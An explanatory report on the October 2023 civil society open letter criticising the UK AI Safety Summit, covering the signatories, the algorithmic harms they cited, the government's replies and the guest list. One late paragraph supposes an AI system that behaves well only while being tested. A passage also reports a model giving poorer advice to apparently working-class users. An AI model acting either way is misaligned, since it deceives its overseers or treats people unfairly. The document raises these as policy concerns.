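# The October 2023 civil society open letter on the UK AI Safety Summit

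## What was the summit, and who wrote to the Prime Minister about it?

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then UK Prime Minister, about the AI Safety Summit, which his government opened two days later. They complained that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by artificial intelligence (AI), and that civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as unions, charities and rights groups) had played only a "selective and limited" part in it.

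### The summit

The AI Safety Summit was an intergovernmental meeting held on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Sunak announced it in June, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran it. The UK Government explained in a public introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the meeting would concentrate on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. This definition sets no fixed level of capability, so what it covers changes as the technology advances. In a discussion paper for the summit, the government gave as its main examples the large language models (systems that learn from very large amounts of text) behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

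Most of the discussion was to be about two kinds of risk from these models. One was misuse, such as using a model to help prepare a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour departs from human values and intentions. Officials acknowledged that AI also raised problems of misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but left those to domestic policy and existing international processes. Four of the summit's five objectives concerned the safety of frontier AI: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international cooperation, measures for individual organisations to take, and joint research. The fifth was to show how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

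The government also kept the meeting small, at around 100 participants. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, explained the limit in a thread on X in early October. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), he said that Bletchley Park was a small venue and that the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion. Tech Monitor quoted more of the thread, in which he said the places would be split roughly equally among cabinet ministers, chief executives of frontier companies, academics and "representatives of international civil society". An even split would have given civil society about 25 seats. Clifford restricted the company places to firms building the most powerful models, and denied that this would help large firms shut out smaller ones. He argued that companies with potentially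 dangerous systems should face more scrutiny, while companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate.

People without an invitation could contribute before the summit. In October, the government held four official events with the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI), the British Academy, the Royal Society and the trade body techUK. Clifford and the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, also answered questions from the public online.

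The government opens its introduction by claiming that the current technological revolution "will fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another". The people who wrote to Sunak quoted that sentence in their letter.

### The three coordinators

Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. All three were campaigning on AI or data before the summit, and each had its own reason to object to the guest list.

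Jeni Tennison started Connected by Data in March 2022, after leaving the Open Data Institute. Tennison's reason, given in its *Annual Report 2022-23*, was that many academics and think tanks argued that the public should take part in decisions about data, but nobody was campaigning to make it happen. The organisation wants communities to have "a powerful say" over data and AI. The summit, a closed meeting of ministers, executives, academics and invited representatives, fell far short of that. Adam Cantwell-Corn, who had joined Connected by Data in January 2023 as senior campaigns and policy officer, spoke for it on the letter. He also objected more broadly to what he called the "domination of AI policy by narrow interests" in the UK and abroad.

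The TUC is the federation of 48 British unions, with about 5.5 million members in 2023. Its main concern was algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor, assess or dismiss workers. In September 2023 the TUC launched a taskforce to draft a law on AI at work, because the government's white paper of that March had proposed only principles without statutory force. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, chaired the advisory committee jointly with Gina Neff of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. The committee's other members came from well outside the union movement. They included techUK, the professional body for personnel managers, and Conservative, Labour and Scottish National Party MPs. Among the protections that the TUC wanted in law were a duty on employers to consult unions about "high risk" AI and a right for workers to have a human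 review decisions that an AI system had made. (The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2024) and its partners published the draft bill the following April.)

At that launch, almost two months before the letter, the taskforce had already asked the government to invite workers' groups and the voluntary sector to the summit alongside business, so the government had had time to consider the request when the letter repeated it. Mary Towers, the TUC policy officer who led its project on AI and the management of people at work, seems to have expected little by the time of an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering. Asked for one outcome from the summit, Towers hoped for a commitment that a range of voices would be present at such discussions in future, "even if they are not there for the upcoming summit". Towers called the risks of more advanced AI worthy of attention, but the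 TUC worried that governments would overlook immediate harms while they considered future ones.

Open Rights Group campaigns in the UK for privacy and free expression online. Abby Burke, its policy manager for data rights and privacy, objected that British public bodies were already using AI and automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Those systems were outside the summit's main focus. In the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Burke added that the government had left out people experiencing these harms and had let the businesses that profit from AI set the national agenda. The group also opposed the government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament. It called this the "Data Grab Bill" because it believed people would lose power to act when others used their data against them.

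Connected by Data was also fighting that bill and was the closest link between the campaigns. According to its *Annual Report 2023–24*, it convened a network of more than 40 civil society organisations that opposed the bill. It had worked with the TUC since at least June 2023, when the two held an event in Parliament where workers told politicians about their experience of AI. It also sat on the advisory group for the TUC's draft law.

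The organisers have published little about who drafted the letter or how they gathered the signatures, but they have described the groundwork. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *Weeknotes*, described a year of regular calls, away days and groups on the messaging app Signal, which Connected by Data set up so that organisations with scattered projects could act together. Cantwell-Corn conceded that the members "don't all share the same analysis or focus". Hollis (2023), in *Connected Conversation*, recorded that Connected by Data also held a private meeting in the week before the summit, largely of civil society groups, about the framing of the summit and the meaning of "safety". Only the participants received the notes. Connected by Data later described the aim as "common understanding and purpose" among the groups. Many signatures probably came through these contacts, though neither Cantwell-Corn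 nor Hollis says so.

### The signatories

The largest signatories by membership were union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* has figures for three of them:

| Federation | Members | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | 12.5 million | 60 unions in the United States |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | 45 million | 93 organisations in 41 European countries |
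| International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) | 191 million | 167 countries and territories |

These numbers cannot be added together, since the AFL-CIO and the TUC both belong to the ITUC. They also don't measure how many members knew about the letter or agreed with it. But the main international bodies of organised labour did share the TUC's complaint. UNI Global Union, an international federation, signed with its European region, and its general secretary, Christy Hoffman, called the exclusion of workers' voices "shameful".

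Several British unions signed in their own right, including Unite, Unison, Prospect, the National Union of Journalists, United Tech and Allied Workers, and the shopworkers' union Usdaw, which had over 350,000 members. Usdaw's general secretary, Paddy Lillis, was more partisan than the letter. In Usdaw's *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023), he wrote that it was "no surprise" that a Conservative Prime Minister would not engage with unions, and contrasted this with the pandemic, when ministers, employers and unions had devised the furlough scheme together.

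The human rights organisations that signed included Amnesty International, Liberty, Article 19, Privacy International and Access Now. Consumers International also signed, as did 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, and Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers obtain the data that platforms hold on them. Signatories from the technology world included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group. The Open Data Institute, which Tim Berners-Lee co-founded, confirmed that week that it had signed. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, signed too, and wanted the quality of work to have a special place in the debate on responsible AI.

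Some of the individual signatories knew the technology well and had advised the government they were now criticising. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the AI Council, an expert committee that advised ministers. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation until ministers disbanded the board in September 2023.

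It is unclear from the press releases how many organisations signed the letter. The TUC's release first describes the signatories as "more than 100 UK and international organisations, experts and campaigners", and a few lines later as "more than 100 civil society organisations". Cantwell-Corn's version, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, contains both phrases. The first phrase is safer because the signatories included academics and other individuals. The releases give no separate figure for organisations and refer readers to the letter's website for the full list.

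The releases mention "individuals associated to" the AI Council, the Alan Turing Institute and the British Computing Society, but do not list the three bodies themselves as signatories. Some reports, including one by the British Safety Council, did name the Turing Institute as a signatory. The institute was a partner in the government's official programme before the summit, so its signature would have meant that a government partner was publicly attacking the event, not just that some people who worked with the institute disagreed with the government's approach.

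### What the organisers did that week besides protest

The letter appeared on the first day of the AI Fringe, a series of public events held in London and across the UK from 30 October to 3 November. The Fringe was separate from the summit but not opposed to it. Donelan spoke at its opening, and its partners included Google DeepMind, Accenture and techUK as well as Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. Its organisers described it as a complement to the official meeting, with a wider range of speakers and subjects beyond frontier AI.

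On 31 October all three coordinators were due to speak at the AI and Society Forum, an "unconference" (a meeting whose participants shape the programme) at the Wellcome Collection in London. Connected by Data used its session to ask what the critics would have put on the summit's agenda instead. The 45-minute workshop, described in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (Freeguard, 2023), started from twelve "governance challenges" that a House of Commons committee had identified. These ranged from bias and privacy to existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable, irreversible catastrophe. Participants thought the list focused too much on things and too little on people, so they added their own topics and voted on which to develop. All five winners were topics they had added: people power, equity, democracy, economic growth and regulatory capture,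 in which an industry gains control over the rules that should bind it.

Each group then planned a summit around its theme. The equity group wanted computing power to become a basic utility and communities to own some of the intellectual property. The democracy group proposed a treaty on regulatory standards, and the group on regulatory capture asked the government for an "AI human rights framework". This was a brief exercise among people who had chosen to attend, many of them presumably already critics of the summit, so the vote doesn't measure wider opinion. It does show that their priorities were far from the official programme. No group chose existential risk or the committee's challenge on employment, although work was central to the TUC's case.

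Connected by Data's other project, the People's Panel on AI, brought in members of the public who had no such stake. According to Connected by Data's *Behind the scenes*, the idea began about a month earlier with a podcast about citizens' juries and a short concept note. The Sortition Foundation, which runs lotteries for citizens' assemblies, selected people at random to reflect the country's mix of age, gender, ethnicity, region, deprivation and familiarity with AI. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) of 27 October had said there would be twelve members, but eleven took part. Over four days they attended Fringe sessions, questioned experts, tried out AI tools and watched the summit's livestream, and professional facilitators guided their discussions. They agreed seven recommendations, including a global governing body for AI, a British system of governance with citizens "at the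 heart of decision making", training for workers, and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open when something went wrong. Eleven people are too few to represent a country, and the Fringe's organisers acknowledged that the members did not agree on every point. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Davies also noted that many of the recommendations call for more public involvement and drew on the members' experience of the panel. The panel is better evidence for a practical claim, that people with little prior knowledge of AI could learn enough in a week to make specific proposals about how to govern it.

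## What did the letter argue, and what evidence stood behind it?

The signatories made their case in about 300 words, which the TUC printed in full with its press release. They cited no studies, court rulings or figures. By October 2023 there was good evidence for several of the harms they described, but it was much stronger for some than others.

### The complaints about the summit

The first half of the letter is about the summit itself. Besides complaining about exclusion, the signatories objected that it took place behind closed doors. A guest list is largely enough to check both complaints. They also called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. That is a judgement about the risks, and they gave no argument to support it. By "remote" they seem to have meant far off in time rather than unlikely, since they wrote in the next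 sentence that present harms "are not distant". But a distant danger can still need early work if the precautions take years to build. The phrase "existential risks" also covers only part of the official programme, which included cyber attacks and other misuse that could do great damage without threatening human survival.

They added that the companies building these systems "now seek to shape the rules", an argument about conflict of interest. A large developer might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or prefer that ministers discuss hypothetical future models and leave its current products alone. Governments therefore have good reason to check what companies tell them and to hear from people with other interests. The dangers may still be real, since a company can benefit from a warning that is true.

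Andrew Pakes, deputy general secretary of the union Prospect, told Davenport in the interview *Andrew Pakes of Prospect union* that talk of AI destroying the world was "a convenient way for overlooking the very real impacts of everyday AI". He also accused the government of "a deliberate strategy" to ignore the nature of work. He offered no evidence of that intention, and the letter does not make the accusation. His reasons for signing were more concrete. Prospect's members were already encountering software that watched them, allocated their tasks and managed them minute by minute. Pakes called himself a "tech optimist" and wanted workers and unions to help plan the changes.

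Mary Towers of the TUC put the disagreement more narrowly. She told Sky News, in an article that Newsio republished, that work on future risks should not come "at the expense of dealing with existing harms". Her objection depends on a trade-off between the two, which is real at a two-day meeting because time is limited, but less obvious for a whole government, which can assign them to different departments.

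### "Fired from your job by algorithm"

Dismissal is the best documented of the harms in the letter. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases involving drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers relied mainly on Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

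*Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious activity, and then two members of Uber's risk team made the final decision. Uber argued that this last step made the decisions human. The court disagreed for three of the drivers, because Uber could not explain how its staff had influenced the outcome and there was no sign that anyone had asked the drivers for their side. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. According to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose barrister Jacob Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer, the court found the reviews were little more than "a purely symbolic act". It also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets entitled them to withhold an explanation.

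Uber did not give the explanation that the court had ordered. In October 2023, a few weeks before the letter, the Amsterdam District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 to two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The App Drivers & Couriers Union reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the company had sent more information about its human reviews but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors behind the decisions. Worker Info Exchange, one of the letter's signatories, had brought the case.

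These rulings concern a handful of platform drivers, so we can't infer from them how often employers dismiss people by software. But they support the signatories' claim that the harm was already happening. They also show that a fairly simple system can take away someone's income, since a set of fraud rules fell far short of the government's definition of frontier AI.

The dispute has grown since then. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for suspending or removing drivers with no human involvement. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, traces it to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber plans to appeal. It told Sterling (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that it had never automated permanent removals and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost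 their accounts because of low ratings in 2021.

British law has moved the other way. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Organisations may now let a computer alone make most significant decisions about people, provided they inform the person affected, hear their objections and offer human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The employment law firm Littler judges that they make automated decisions significantly easier for employers in the UK than in the EU.

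The EU has meanwhile adopted a directive that gives platform workers access to human review of significant decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). However, Stawiska reported that only four member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline to put it into national law (*Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026).

### "Unfairly profiled for a loan"

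A Finnish case matches the letter's next example almost exactly. In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a man in his thirties who wanted to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, and the company did not ask about his income. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* explains that the scoring system gave him points based on how common bad credit records were in the groups he belonged to. He lost points for being a man and for speaking Finnish as his first language, and would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The system also counted his rural address against him, although Finland's discrimination tribunal found that where he lived did not indicate his ability to pay.

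The tribunal ruled in 2018 that this was multiple discrimination and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if it continued. Svea Ekonomi objected that no outside body should set its credit criteria, but it did not appeal. A data protection official also ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decision to the applicant, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

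The British evidence was thinner. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which represents consumers to the UK's financial regulator, commissioned a review that appeared three months before the letter. The review, *Financial Services firms' personal data use* (2023), explains how a postcode can become a proxy for ethnicity. If a neighbourhood has many residents from ethnic minorities, a model can treat its residents differently without recording anyone's ethnicity. Experts widely assumed that this was happening, but the researchers found it hard to prove that algorithms caused the bias. Outsiders could not inspect the systems, and firms often lacked the data on ethnicity or disability needed to check their own decisions. Much of the evidence on ethnicity came from the United States.

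The review also cites a survey by the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which firms had refused a financial product to 9% of Black respondents and 6% of white respondents in the previous two years. This difference could have several causes. In March 2022, Citizens Advice found a larger gap in car insurance, for which people of colour paid on average £250 more than white people. That finding concerns insurance rather than lending, and the charity acknowledged that many factors probably contributed.

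Later evidence has not settled the matter. The FCA studied mortgage prices and, as Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reported, found no apparent difference by ethnicity, sex, sexual orientation or health after allowing for the type of mortgage and the borrower's risk. But different groups held different types of mortgage, and the FCA could not tell whether they had chosen them or had been unable to get others. Because the study looked at the prices borrowers pay, it also left out people whom lenders turned away, and the letter seems to have been about those people. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee was still warning that automated financial decisions could exclude disadvantaged customers, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026).

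### Surveillance, policing and market power

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident represented by the rights group Liberty, brought the leading British case on biometric surveillance against South Wales Police. The force had scanned an estimated 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018 using live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the practice unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, and because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges did not ban the technology, and they rejected Bridges's argument that its use had been disproportionate. The ruling therefore supports a complaint about weak legal controls better than it supports the word "authoritarian". The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework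 in December 2025.

The signatories also called predictive policing "discredited". London's Metropolitan Police had used a database called the Gangs Matrix to score people by their supposed risk of gang violence. Amnesty International reported in 2018 that 78% of the people on it were Black, and the Information Commissioner found later that year that the force had broken data protection law. In 2022, after a legal challenge by Liberty, the police accepted that they had run it unlawfully. This evidence concerns fairness and legality more than accuracy. The American news site The Markup tested accuracy by checking 23,631 predictions that software had made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. It reported on 2 October 2023 that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Results from one American city can't discredit every such system, but they were a serious warning. The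 Metropolitan Police retired the matrix in 2024, but Amnesty found in 2025 that almost three-quarters of UK forces were using some form of predictive policing.

In explaining why it signed, Amnesty described a harm that the letter leaves out. In Amnesty International's *Sunak's AI Summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of the technology*, Damini Satija, who led its work on algorithms, attacked Sunak for promoting AI the week before as a way to "clamp down" on benefit fraud. She argued that an earlier British system had unfairly singled out disabled people for investigation. She also cited Amnesty's 2021 research on the Dutch tax authorities, whose system for detecting childcare benefit fraud had discriminated by race. These cases were strong evidence for the letter because governments themselves had used the systems against people who depended on the state for income.

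The last harm was economic, with "a handful of big tech companies" squeezing out small businesses and artists. In September 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority had published its first report on foundation models, the general-purpose models that other firms build products on. It warned that a few companies could gain or entrench market power, but also thought competition might develop well. The signatories wrote as though the harm was already happening, which went further than the regulator's warning. By April 2024 the authority was more worried and had identified more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same large firms.

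Artists had a more immediate complaint, about companies that trained AI on copyrighted work. Newsio noted that bodies such as the Society of Authors and the Publishers Association were asking Sunak to take a tougher line on these companies. English courts have not yet decided whether such training is lawful. The High Court rejected most of the photo agency Getty Images' case against the developer Stability AI in November 2025, but Getty had already dropped its claim about training.

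### Do present harms prepare us for future ones?

After listing the harms, the signatories wrote that tackling them "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". This was their answer to anyone who thought the summit had to choose between the two. It is the weakest step in the letter's argument, because they did not explain how tackling the listed harms would help manage future risks.

A good argument for it is that a regulator that has learned to examine a bank's lending model will have staff, legal powers and inspection habits that it can use against the larger danger. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee also wanted the FCA and the Bank of England to run stress tests for market shocks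 that automated systems might trigger. Auditing and liability could carry over too, because companies that have to explain their systems and pay for the damage they cause have a reason to be careful with the next system.

The Uber case is relevant to the many plans for controlling advanced AI that rely on a person to approve what the system does. In Amsterdam, Uber could not show that its staff had exercised real judgement over a set of fraud rules. Reviewers will probably find it harder to question a system that is faster and more capable than they are. Courts and regulators that work out now what counts as real oversight will be better prepared for such systems. Towers described another link in her interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, saying that generative AI, which includes the frontier models, had "turbo boosted" problems of privacy and inequality that simpler workplace systems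 had already caused.

But these methods work best on harms that people can see and that money can at least partly repair. Uber's drivers knew they had lost their accounts, and they could sue. Even so, the French complaint was filed in 2020 about conduct that began in 2018, and the fine came in 2026. That would be too slow for a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, where the first case could be a catastrophe. Preventing it means testing models for dangerous abilities before release and protecting them from theft. Loss of control is a different problem. An audit that compares loan refusals between ethnic groups would not reveal whether a system behaves well only while people are testing it.

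Researchers who worry about these dangers have asked for measures that enforcing discrimination law would not produce. In May 2024, 25 leading AI scientists warned that governments had done too little since the Bletchley summit, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). For the most capable future systems, their paper in *Science* proposed licences, powers to halt development and security strong enough to resist state hackers.

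The word "will" in the signatories' claim is therefore too strong. Work on present harms can give governments some of what they need to deal with later ones, mainly competent regulators and enforceable duties, but the most dangerous cases need separate preparation. The Elders, a group of former political leaders, have made the more defensible claim that the idea of AI safety should include social, political and economic effects. One can accept that without believing that progress on one kind of risk brings progress on the other.

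### An "equal seat at the table"

The signatories ended by asking that a wide range of experts and "the voices of communities most exposed to AI harms" have a powerful say and an equal seat, both at the summit and in the work after it. With two days to go, the government could hardly rebuild the guest list, so the request was more realistic for the later work. The signatories did not explain "equal", which could have meant a fixed share of the places, a role in setting the agenda or a vote on what the meeting agreed.

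Towers had a clearer model for the workplace, though the letter included none of its details. She wanted unions and employers to agree to set up committees through which workers, helped by an expert, could influence which systems an employer bought and how it used them. She cited the Writers Guild of America, which had just won its members control over when AI is used to produce creative material.

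The signatories also named no law, no person or group the government should have invited, and no item it should have added to the agenda. They could have named the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which two of the coordinators were already fighting. When the Amsterdam court penalised Uber that October, James Farrar, the drivers' union leader, complained in the ADCU release that the bill would strip British workers of protections against automated decisions. Leaving the bill out probably made the letter easier to sign for groups with different priorities, but it also meant that Sunak had no specific demand to accept or refuse.

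## How did the government answer, and does the record support it?

Neither Sunak nor DSIT appears to have published a reply to the letter, but ministers and officials responded to the same complaints from June until the end of November. They argued that civil society had a proper place at the summit and that the government was dealing with other harms through domestic policy. The guest list and accounts of the discussions support some of what they said about civil society. The record does not support them on the TUC's main grievance, because no trade union attended.

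### What ministers said before the summit

On 26 June 2023, the Archbishop of York told the House of Lords he was slightly concerned that the summit would be a gathering of business leaders, and asked whether people from civil society would be there. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, replied that the government had not yet settled the guests or the agenda but would have "a broad church" (UK Parliament, 2023). In a written answer to an MP, published by UK Parliament, the government said it "looks forward to welcoming representatives from civil society". The government did not promise a place to any particular group in either answer. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) was narrower, describing a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area".

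About two weeks before the summit, DSIT told The Citizens, a non-profit that campaigns on democracy and data rights, that it did not confirm attendees "this far in advance". It called this "entirely normal", according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit* (2023).

Baroness O'Grady, a former leader of the TUC, asked whether the summit would address automated hiring and firing, intrusive surveillance and discrimination at work, how workers' concerns would reach it, and whether the government planned to invite someone from the TUC. In an answer listed under 26 October in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2023), Camrose said the summit was "not focused on AI’s impact on the labour market and workers’ rights". He thanked union representatives for "the analysis they have shared" and looked forward to hearing more from them afterwards. He did not answer the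 question about an invitation.

Four days before the letter, the TUC therefore had good reason to think it would not get a place. Camrose's thanks were also hard to reconcile with the government's test for guests, since unions that had sent ministers their analysis of AI had presumably thought about it. His better argument was that the summit concerned frontier models, while most of the unions' evidence concerned simpler software. But he acknowledged in the same answer that AI "both at the frontier and not" could pose these wider risks to society.

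Sunak defended the choice of subject on 26 October at the Royal Society, in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He put losing control of AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", said some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. But he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act anyway, especially when the developers themselves were giving the warning. Calling this "speculation", as the signatories did, is not enough to answer him, because he allowed for the uncertainty.

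Sunak was less convincing on regulation, when he asked how a government could "write laws that make sense for something we don’t yet fully understand". This is a poor reason to wait on automated dismissal or credit scoring, which courts and tribunals had already examined in detail, though it is a reasonable worry about models that nobody has built yet. He mentioned civil society once, as one of the groups coming to Bletchley, and spent longer defending the invitation to China.

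On 31 October, the day after the letter, DSIT published an account of its engagement before the summit. The government counted 24 events, with ministers at most of them, and hundreds of participants. It had worked with the Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs, and the British Standards Institution, as well as the four partners it had announced earlier. Chief executives, venture capital firms and think tanks had their own roundtables. The account does not name any union or describe any session for workers.

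Participants in these events raised several of the letter's concerns, including bias, the effect of AI on jobs and the advantage that complex rules could give to large companies. But DSIT warned that a view in its summary might have come from only one person. It had also published the summit's five objectives before inviting these contributions, so participants had little chance to change what the summit was for. Criticism over the summer may have had more effect. In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that the original proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity", and that the government had since extended it to risks such as misinformation.

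The closest thing to a government reply to the letter is a line in AP's article on the summit. *Cutting-Edge AI Raises Fears About Risks to Humanity* mentions the letter in a sentence and, further down, reports that the government "insists it will have the right mix of attendees". AP named no spokesperson and did not present the line as an answer to the signatories. PoliticsHome and Computer Weekly covered the letter at greater length but included no government comment on it. Computer Weekly used passages from Sunak's speech instead.

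### What they said afterwards

At the closing press conference on 2 November, someone asked Sunak whether the summit should have dealt with nearer risks, such as job losses. Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world says Sunak* reports that he called AI a "copilot" that could help almost everybody work better and faster. The BBC's *AI summit* adds that he offered a better education system in answer to people's anxiety about work. Sunak was responding to the worry that AI would replace workers, although the question was about the summit's agenda. He also did not address the harms in the letter, since a better education does little to protect someone from dismissal by a faulty algorithm.

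Clifford and Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT, gave a fuller defence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The Labour MP Dawn Butler said that some organisations had felt left out. Mian answered that reports before the summit had described a division between civil society groups, which worried about present risks, and companies and technical organisations, which worried about existential ones. He called that division "massively oversold", because the civil society groups on the list did not all care about the same kind of risk and companies worked on bias too.

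Clifford rejected reports that the summit had excluded bias. Each roundtable had opened with a presentation from the government's new AI Safety Institute, and one was about bias and social harms. It showed a model giving less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class. Clifford also acknowledged that the summit had not settled whether discrimination and "unequal economic impact" should count as safety issues. Neither witness mentioned trade unions during the session, and no MP asked about them.

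The government's last answer came on 28 November, after an MP asked it to publish the invitation and attendance lists. Saqib Bhatti, a junior minister, replied that the government had engaged widely to reflect "a diverse range of perspectives", and pointed to the list of organisations that had attended. He did not supply the invitation list, so the official record does not show whether absent groups declined or were never invited.

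### Was the government dealing with present harms elsewhere?

The government's defence of a narrow summit depended partly on how it was handling the issues the summit left out. Camrose had told O'Grady that equality, human rights and data protection law already applied to AI, that existing regulators would follow the principles in the March white paper, and that workers could go to specialist tribunals.

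At the November hearing, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, pressed Mian on whether those regulators had the powers they needed. Mian said DSIT had concluded that the Information Commissioner did. When Clark asked to see the assessment, Mian offered to follow up on the request. He could not say whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to deal with deepfakes during an election. Clark also noted that a government standard for disclosing the algorithms used by public bodies was voluntary and had produced only six reports in over a year.

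Clifford made a good argument for the government's approach. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that, outside general-purpose models, AI mostly increases the scale of familiar harms, so regulators may need more staff and skills rather than new powers. Clark accepted that this could be true but thought the government should check rather than assume it. To show that the rules were keeping up, Mian also listed recent and pending laws, including the data protection bill that Connected by Data and Open Rights Group were opposing.

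### Who was on the guest list?

The UK Government's list of confirmed attendees, updated on 31 October, has 120 entries besides the UK itself: 27 governments, seven multilateral bodies, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 organisations under "academia and civil society". On those totals alone, the complaint about civil society looks weak, since that last group is the largest.

But it combines two groups to which Clifford had originally promised separate shares of the places. By a rough count, 27 of the 46 are universities, research institutes, national academies or public bodies. These include the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body that Clifford chaired, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which belongs to the African Union.

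Of the remaining 19 entries, seven are organisations that work largely on the dangers of advanced AI or fund such work, including the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. Three are large American think tanks. Six focus on the harms of existing systems, digital rights or the public's say over technology: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Centre for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Mozilla Foundation.

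| What counts as civil society | Entries | Share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything under "academia and civil society" | 46 | 38% |
| The same, without universities, research institutes, academies and public bodies | 19 | 16% |
| Groups focused on existing harms, digital rights or public participation | 6 | 5% |
| Trade unions | 0 | 0% |

The categories are inexact. The 19 include Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company with its own entry, while the company column includes EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The list also gives organisations rather than people, so it does not show how many attendees each side had.

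Groups that worry about existential risk are civil society in the ordinary sense, since they are outside government and business. They can also criticise AI companies severely, and the Future of Life Institute had called that March for a pause in training the most powerful models. If they count, a fair number of independent groups attended, though fewer than the quarter that Clifford's even split implied. The signatories seem to have had in mind organisations that speak for people AI already affects. By that standard, six is a small number, and all six are research or advocacy bodies rather than organisations that workers or benefit claimants join and run.

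Mian was therefore right that the groups on the list had varied concerns. Some of the letter's supporters also overstated their case. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group complained that the government had excluded "critical expert and activist voices", but the list included the Algorithmic Justice League and AI Now, both well-known critics of the industry. Two groups on the list, AI Now and Mozilla, were also among the signatories that the TUC named in its release. The letter's phrase, "selective and limited", is more accurate.

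The absence of unions is harder to defend. The trade body techUK represented employers and technology firms, and the largest developers had the Frontier Model Forum as well as their own places, but workers had no equivalent. Hannah O'Rourke wrote in Progress' *Sunak's AI Safety Summit* that the commercial and non-commercial guests were also unequal in resources. Five of the companies were together worth $6.55 trillion, whereas the Alan Turing Institute, one of the larger non-commercial guests, had an annual income of £51 million.

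### What did they discuss?

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the eight roundtables that made up the first day. Three dealt with the dangers of frontier models: misuse, sudden jumps in capability and loss of control. A fourth covered the models' effects on society, including crime, elections and global inequality. The other four asked what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. No company executive chaired a session; four chairs came from governments and four from organisations listed under academia and civil society.

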